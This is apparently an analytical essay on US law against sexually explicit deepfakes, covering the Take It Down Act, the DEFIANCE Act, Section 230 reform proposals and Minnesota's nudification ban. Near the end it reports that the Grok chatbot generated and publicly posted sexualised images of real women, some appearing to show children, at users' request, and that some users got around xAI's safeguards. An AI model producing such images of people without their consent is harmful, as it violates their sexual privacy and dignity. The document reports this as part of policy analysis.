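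States have not agreed on common terms. Tech Policy Press found that state laws used terms such as "counterfeit intimate image" and "digitally altered sexual image", but found none that used CCRI's preferred phrase, "sexually explicit digital forgeries". Some federal bills had adopted it.

### The Take It Down Act's offences

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences, with separate ones for real images and digital forgeries, for adults and minors, and for publication and threats.

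To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the consent of the identifiable person it depicts. They must also prove that the defendant intended the publication to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that it did. The offence excludes matters of public concern and anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

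The Act's harm requirement is a compromise on motive. A man who posts a fake nude of a stranger as a joke can still be guilty if prosecutors can show that it harmed her. The model law would not require this. For images of minors, the Act requires neither harm nor lack of consent, but the poster must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to sexually arouse any person. Separate child-exploitation laws cover the worst material.

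People may publish sexual images of themselves, and the Act exempts good-faith disclosures to the police and disclosures for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes. Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor carries up to three. Threats to publish real images carry the same maximums. For threats involving forgeries, the maximums are eighteen months for an adult and thirty months for a minor, and prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. The Act therefore punishes threats no more heavily than publication, whereas Citron suggested that sextortion might deserve heavier penalties than other invasions of sexual privacy.

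The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service points out that a court could read the word as requiring dissemination to the public, so that emailing a forgery to one person would not count. The Act would then have much the same gap as Maryland's law, even though a fake sent only to a woman's employer can get her fired.

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, and he harassed his victims with calls, texts and posts. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries.

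404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that the first man sentenced under the Act received fifteen years and that his devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. The sentence covered all of his crimes, so it shows little about what the Act adds. Prosecutors could have pursued him for threats and stalking without it. The prosecution of a man who posted one fake of one woman and never contacted her would be a better test.

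The Department of Justice has also seized the domain names of sites that published nude forgeries of famous women, including CFAKE.com. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, credited the Act with providing the tools to do this. One of the main obstacles to the lawsuits and prosecutions Citron discussed is the difficulty of identifying the people who made the images. Seizing a domain can stop publication on a site even when nobody can identify them, but it doesn't remove copies from other sites.

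### Where the Act is narrower than Citron's draft

The biggest difference is that Citron's draft would punish someone who fabricates an intimate image and keeps it private, while the Take It Down Act covers only publication and threats. Congress thereby avoided the hardest free-speech case, an image that only its maker sees. In England and Wales, Parliament went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Magistrates try the offence, so the maximum sentence is a matter of months, compared with five or ten years in Citron's draft. A legislature can therefore treat fabrication as a wrong in itself, as Citron does, without adopting her penalties.

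The Take It Down Act also requires more nudity than the definition Citron recommended. For the term "private area", she pointed legislators to the federal Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004, which includes genitals, buttocks and female breasts even when covered by underwear. The Take It Down Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 federal civil law, which covers sexually explicit conduct and uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. A fake of a woman posing in her underwear would usually not be covered.

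On this point Franks is closer to Congress than to Citron. Her model law requires nakedness or a sexual act, and she warns that broad definitions of nudity could criminalize parents who share pictures of their babies in the bath. Citron's definition suits up-skirt photographs, which typically show underwear. Applied to fabricated images, it would cover much material that is degrading but fairly mild, and her draft would make creating any of it a felony.

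Citron's draft does not require a fake to look real. Under the Act, a digital forgery must be one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic image. This requirement excludes cartoons and crude collages, a limit that Citron's argument from choice lacks. But it gives some defendants an argument about labels. A caption reading "AI-generated" leaves the picture itself looking authentic, but a defendant who stamps those words across the picture can argue that no reasonable person would take it for a photograph.

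Franks wanted legislation to state expressly that labelling a deepfake as fake is no defence. She told the subcommittee that people in sexual deepfakes feel exposed and humiliated even when a site's name, such as MrDeepFakes, makes clear that its videos are fake. She also said that labels tend to disappear as images spread, and that repeated exposure to false information can lead people to remember it as true. Her point about humiliation supports Citron's view that the wrong lies in taking away a person's choice, while her other two points depend on people eventually being fooled.

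Franks also offered precedents for punishing fakes that nobody believes. One was the false-light tort, which is not much help because it requires a false impression. The federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, which combines real children's faces with adult bodies, is a closer match, but legislatures have much more room to restrict speech when protecting children.

The Act's two-year maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is well below Citron's five or ten years, but it still meets her demand for a felony, which federal law defines as any crime punishable by more than a year in prison. CCRI's 2017 survey offers some evidence that severity matters. When it asked people who admitted sharing images what might have stopped them, 60% chose harsh criminal penalties as the most effective deterrent, though they were guessing about something they had already done. Franks herself accepts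 that solid evidence of deterrence is hard to find, and that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. If she is right, the number of ordinary cases that prosecutors bring will matter more than the difference between two years and five.

### The right to sue

The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue, but in 2022, when Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act, it created a federal right to sue over the disclosure of intimate images. Revision Legal, a law firm, explains that victims can recover their actual losses or $150,000, plus lawyers' fees, and that courts can order the defendant to stop and may let the plaintiff use a pseudonym. Agreeing to the creation of an image, or sharing it with one person, is not consent to its wider disclosure. Citron applies the same principle to a woman who sends her partner a nude photograph.

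The 2022 law doesn't mention fakes, so it is unsettled whether the law covers them. The Congressional Research Service sets out arguments on both sides. The Take It Down Act has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", which suggests that Congress sees them as different and that the 2022 law, which uses only the first term, is limited to real images. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the first term already covers both. The second reading seems slightly better, because the Act adds the word "authentic" where it refers only to real images, but few victims will want to pay for a lawsuit to settle the question.

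The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. According to Semblen's bill tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility, and labelling the image as fake would not protect the defendant. Victims could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from when they discover the image or turn eighteen, whichever is later.

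The bill is much closer to what Citron proposed in 2019 than the criminal law is. It covers fabricating images as well as disclosing them, allows plaintiffs to use pseudonyms, and lets courts order defendants to delete the images. Its basic award is $150,000, compared with a limit of $10,000 in the uniform act that Citron wanted to extend. A man who makes a fake would be liable under the bill even if he labels it as fake before posting it or never shows it to anyone.

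In her 2024 testimony, Franks praised an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act for covering production, solicitation and possession, but said its effect would be severely limited because it offered only a civil remedy. She preferred the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a House bill with both criminal and civil penalties that CCRI had worked on with Representative Joe Morelle. These were Franks's views on behalf of CCRI, not Citron's. The Take It Down Act has since introduced criminal penalties for publication, so the DEFIANCE Act would now supplement a criminal law.

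Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to press for the bill, which the House had still not voted on. She said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

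## Platforms, AI tools and the reform of Section 230

The Take It Down Act's offences and the DEFIANCE Act's proposed right to sue both target individuals, but victims often can't identify them, and they often have no money. The website carrying the image is usually easier to find, but Section 230 protects it from most lawsuits. Citron has wanted to change that since the start of her career. She recalls in *How to Fix Section 230* (Citron, 2023) that a scholar asked whether she intended to "jail communists" when she first pitched the idea in 2008.

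### How the shield works

In 1995 a New York trial court held that the internet service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. It reasoned that Prodigy had become a publisher by filtering out profanity, so a service that moderated some posts risked liability for whatever it missed. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to undo that result. Section 230(c)(1) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and Section 230(c)(2) protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual-property claims or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

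Citron would keep the protection for sites that remove content. Her complaint is about 230(c)(1), which courts have applied even to sites that invited the abuse. That provision protected The Dirty, whose operator selected and posted gossip about people, including nude images. The California Supreme Court also held that Yelp could disregard a court order to remove reviews that a judge had found defamatory. A site hosting a deepfake might therefore be able to ignore an injunction that the victim won against the person who made it.

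Her main example is *Herrick v. Grindr*. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a gay dating app, with nude photographs and invitations to act out rape fantasies at his home. About 1,400 men confronted Herrick over ten months, some believing that his resistance was part of the fantasy. He complained to Grindr repeatedly but received only an automatic reply. He then sued, arguing that the app was defectively designed because it lacked standard ways of recognising and blocking abusive users. The courts dismissed the case under Section 230 before anyone examined what Grindr had done, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

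*Herrick v. Grindr* did not involve a deepfake, but it shows why Citron thinks penalties for perpetrators are not enough. The police did nothing for months, during which Grindr could have blocked the profiles. Some later courts, including a federal appeals court in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), have accepted the defective-design argument that failed for Herrick, so a similar victim might do better today.

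Citron also argues on economic grounds that sites earn money from abuse while victims bear its costs, and that Section 230 blocks the lawsuits that would shift some of those costs back to the sites. Her research assistants found forty sites devoted to nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) in 2013, and by 2020 the count had passed 9,500. The whole web was growing over that period, so the increase doesn't show that Section 230 was responsible. Techdirt, a technology blog that has often criticised her proposals, rejects her premise that websites need a legal threat before they will act. Large companies that depend on advertisers have other reasons to act, but a site that exists to collect stolen nude pictures does not.

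### From three options to a list of duties

In *Sexual Privacy*, Citron set out three possible amendments to Section 230 without choosing between them. The free-speech scholar Geoffrey Stone had suggested denying immunity to services that "knowingly and intentionally leave up unambiguously unlawful content" that seriously harms others. This would have done little about deepfakes in 2019, when few laws made them unambiguously unlawful. Another option, borrowed from trademark law, was to deny immunity to services that solicit or induce illegal material. This would give ordinary social networks no new reason to delete lawful posts.

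Citron and Benjamin Wittes, the founder of the legal publication Lawfare, proposed the broadest amendment. It would give immunity only to services that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. Courts would judge a service's practices as a whole, so a service would not lose immunity for missing one image.

*How to Fix Section 230* combines two of these ideas. Congress would exclude sites that deliberately solicit, encourage or keep up intimate privacy violations, stalking or harassment. Citron's example is the Candid Forum, which invited up-skirt photographs under a cartoon of men in camouflage watching women in bikinis. Other platforms would owe a duty of care, but only when a claim concerned one of those abuses. A platform would have to show that it had:

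- given people a way to report abuse and a process for handling the reports;
- tried to stop the abuse from recurring;
- kept the records that victims need to identify their abusers;
- removed intimate images, real or fake, that someone had shared without consent;
- removed material that a court had found unlawful.

The proposal Citron wrote with Wittes covered every kind of illegality and left juries to decide what was reasonable. She later narrowed it, partly because of the 2018 sex-trafficking amendment, which in her view showed that uncertain liability leads services to overreact. She would also let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or another expert agency update the duties.

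Losing Section 230 immunity would not automatically make a platform liable. Without it, Herrick could have demanded Grindr's records and put the company's conduct before a jury, but he would still have had to prove his claim. If a deepfake is clearly labeled as fake, most existing claims by the woman it depicts fail even against the man who made it, and they would be no stronger against the platform. Section 230 reform therefore helps her most if another law gives her a valid claim.

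The duty would also raise platforms' legal costs, since they could no longer get these cases dismissed at the outset. Citron grants that big companies could absorb this more easily than start-ups, but replies that small sites can do enormous damage, citing Anon-IB, a notorious forum for stolen nude pictures. That is true of Anon-IB, but the costs would also fall on small sites that have done nothing wrong and can't afford to prove it.

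### The 48-hour removal duty

Her proposal reached Congress in July 2024 as the Intimate Privacy Protection Act. According to *Auchincloss Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tackle Rise in Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, the bill would have made platforms' Section 230 immunity conditional on a duty of care that included removing abusive material within 24 hours. Citron and CCRI endorsed it. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

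The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed the following year, imposed a separate duty on platforms without amending Section 230. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' posts have had to let people report intimate images of themselves, real or fabricated, that were published without their consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces the duty in the same way as its consumer-protection rules and can seek civil penalties. Victims can complain to the FTC if a platform ignores their request, but they cannot sue under the Act.

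Critics expect the procedure to remove lawful speech. Unlike the similar procedure in copyright law, the Take It Down Act does not let uploaders contest a removal or penalise people who knowingly misrepresent their claims. Its removal section also lacks the exception for matters of public concern that applies to its criminal offences. Deleting is the safer choice for platforms, because they are immune if they wrongly remove an image in good faith but may face a penalty if they wrongly leave one up.

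CCRI shares much of this criticism. In April 2025 it welcomed the new offences but described the removal provision as highly susceptible to misuse and likely to backfire on victims. It warned that false reports could crowd out genuine ones, and that platforms on good terms with the administration might ignore requests because they expected the FTC not to act against them. President Trump had given some grounds for concern about political use in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

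Citron's duty of care deals better with selective enforcement, because victims could go to court whatever the FTC's priorities were. It is weaker on false reports and lawful speech. Her list includes a removal duty modelled on copyright law but no safeguard against dishonest complaints. She accepts that platforms would sometimes delete material just because somebody disliked it, and calls this "a risk worth taking" to protect victims' own speech. However, her version would put less pressure on platforms than a fixed deadline, because one mistaken refusal would not make their overall practices unreasonable. In 2019 she thought social networks with millions of daily posts could not plausibly answer complaints "within a day or two".

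### The Deepfake Liability Act

Auchincloss tried again on 1 December 2025, when he and Representative Celeste Maloy introduced the *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would amend both Section 230 and the Take It Down Act. Citron calls it "the bill that we need" in *Auchincloss, Maloy introduce bipartisan bill carving out bots & deepfakes* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss. She gave the same statement, word for word, for the 2024 bill. In it she praises a duty to "prevent, investigate, and remove" abuse, although the new bill has no separate requirement to investigate reports.

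To keep Section 230 immunity under the bill, a service would need a reasonable process for addressing cyberstalking and intimate privacy violations. That means preventing them as far as practicable, operating the 48-hour removal procedure, and blocking content that a court has found unlawful. The service would also have to preserve data for legal proceedings about such abuse and use it for nothing else. Since a service can't know in advance which users will become stalkers, it may have to keep data on every user. The bill doesn't limit how long the service may keep these records.

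The bill addresses some of the objections to the Take It Down Act. Removal requests could not cover matters of public concern, and private messaging and storage services would be exempt. People asking for removal would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they were the person depicted or targeted, or that person's representative. They would not have to swear that the image was nonconsensual, and uploaders would still have no way to contest a removal.

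The bill would also delete the criminal offences' exemption for people who publish images of themselves. CCRI had criticised that exemption because a man might use it to publish a sex tape that also showed his partner.

Extending removal to cyberstalking would require platforms to make harder judgments. The bill defines cyberstalking as a deliberate course of conduct that causes substantial distress or fear of bodily harm, and would cause a reasonable person to feel the same. A moderator can often recognise a nude picture on sight, but would need context to decide whether an unpleasant post about a former partner is part of a stalking campaign. The platform would have 48 hours to find that context.

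The bill is also broader than the proposal in Citron's article. She would make the shield conditional only in cases about intimate privacy, stalking or harassment. Read literally, the bill would deny 230(c)(1) protection in every kind of case to a service without the required processes. A restaurant suing a review site for defamation could argue that the site's procedures for handling stalking were inadequate.

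The other difference is who counts as a creator. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's content, and the bill would treat "solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model" as forms of creating content. Citron's exclusion applied to sites that deliberately encouraged particular abuses, but the bill's wording would cover any kind of content and would not require the encouragement to be deliberate.

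The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends.

### Image fingerprints and Citron's work with platforms

Platforms can find copies of an image by hashing it, which means computing a short code that identifies it. In April 2017 Facebook announced that it would hash images its staff had identified as nonconsensual pornography, so that its software could block attempts to repost them. Citron saw obvious benefits and little risk, because it is difficult to reconstruct a picture from its hash.

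Citron gave more qualified support to a pilot programme Facebook announced that November with Australia's e-safety commissioner. People who feared that someone would post their nude photographs could send the pictures to Facebook, which would hash them in advance. Critics asked why anybody should trust Facebook with such pictures, and security experts warned of hacking and of fraudsters posing as the programme. Citron acknowledged these dangers but thought the experiment worth trying, since Facebook deleted the pictures after hashing them and monitored the risks. TikTok and Bumble joined a shared hash database in 2022.

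Hashing is less useful against deepfakes. A woman can submit a real photograph she once sent to a boyfriend, but not a fake she has never seen. Someone whose image is blocked can also generate another with a different hash.

Citron and Franks belonged to a small group that advised Facebook on the programme, and the company invited Citron to speak at staff training sessions. She disclosed this in *Sexual Privacy* and said that she was not paid for her consulting work. *How to Fix Section 230* adds that she began working with Twitter in 2009 and with Facebook and Microsoft in 2012, and later with Spotify, Bumble, TikTok, Snapchat and Twitch.

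This experience gives her detailed knowledge of how moderation works. The duty of care she proposes also draws on industry practices she helped develop, and companies she has advised may find that duty easier to meet than their competitors would. But her proposal would expose those companies to lawsuits that they can now have dismissed.

### Grok as host or creator

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women, often by putting them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in swimwear and did not distinguish images made without consent.

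Citron developed her reforms for companies that host what other people make. With Grok, the user supplied a photograph and an instruction, but xAI's software generated the picture. If xAI compared itself to the maker of a photo editor, the comparison would seem weak, because a person using an editor has to draw the body, whereas Grok fills in everything the user did not specify. There is a good case that xAI at least partly created the images and so had no immunity for them under the existing Section 230. X would have a better claim to protection when its users reposted them.

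The Deepfake Liability Act is meant to settle whether Section 230's immunity covers AI-generated content, and its sponsors say the bill would exclude it. But the phrase "use of a generative model" may not achieve this, since xAI could argue that the person who typed the request was the one using the model.

The federal definition of an intimate image does not cover ordinary bikini pictures of adults, so it excludes many of Grok's images. The removal duty would not have applied to them even if it had been in force in January, and the Deepfake Liability Act keeps the same definition. Citron's broader definition would cover more of them, and her argument from choice applies to all those made without the woman's consent.

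Removing an image is a poor remedy when an AI tool can produce a replacement in seconds. The relevant parts of Citron's framework are the duty to prevent recurrence and the bill's requirement to prevent violations "to the extent practicable", but neither specifies what the developer of an image generator must do.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has regulated the tools directly. Its law, in effect from 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not visible in the original photograph. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law under which the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows such an image to be created. Victims can also sue. *Judge again denies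 X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that only one legislator voted against the law.

xAI sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. One of its complaints, as reported in the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*, is that the definition of "intimate part" covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public. If that is right, the law might reach some of the bikini pictures that federal law leaves out, but it would also be harder to defend as a narrow restriction on speech. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

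On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue. He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it gives little indication of how the court will rule on the appeal. The appeal was still pending in early November.

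xAI says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against creating nudified pictures of real people, and it has begun suing users who it alleges got around them. Under Citron's standard, effective protections would count in the company's favour even if some users defeated them. Under strict liability they would not. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books without knowing what was in them, because sellers would respond by stocking only books they had inspected. Kosseff thinks the Minnesota case may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. A duty of care would be easier to defend on this point, since it penalises a company for failing to take precautions and not for every image that gets through.
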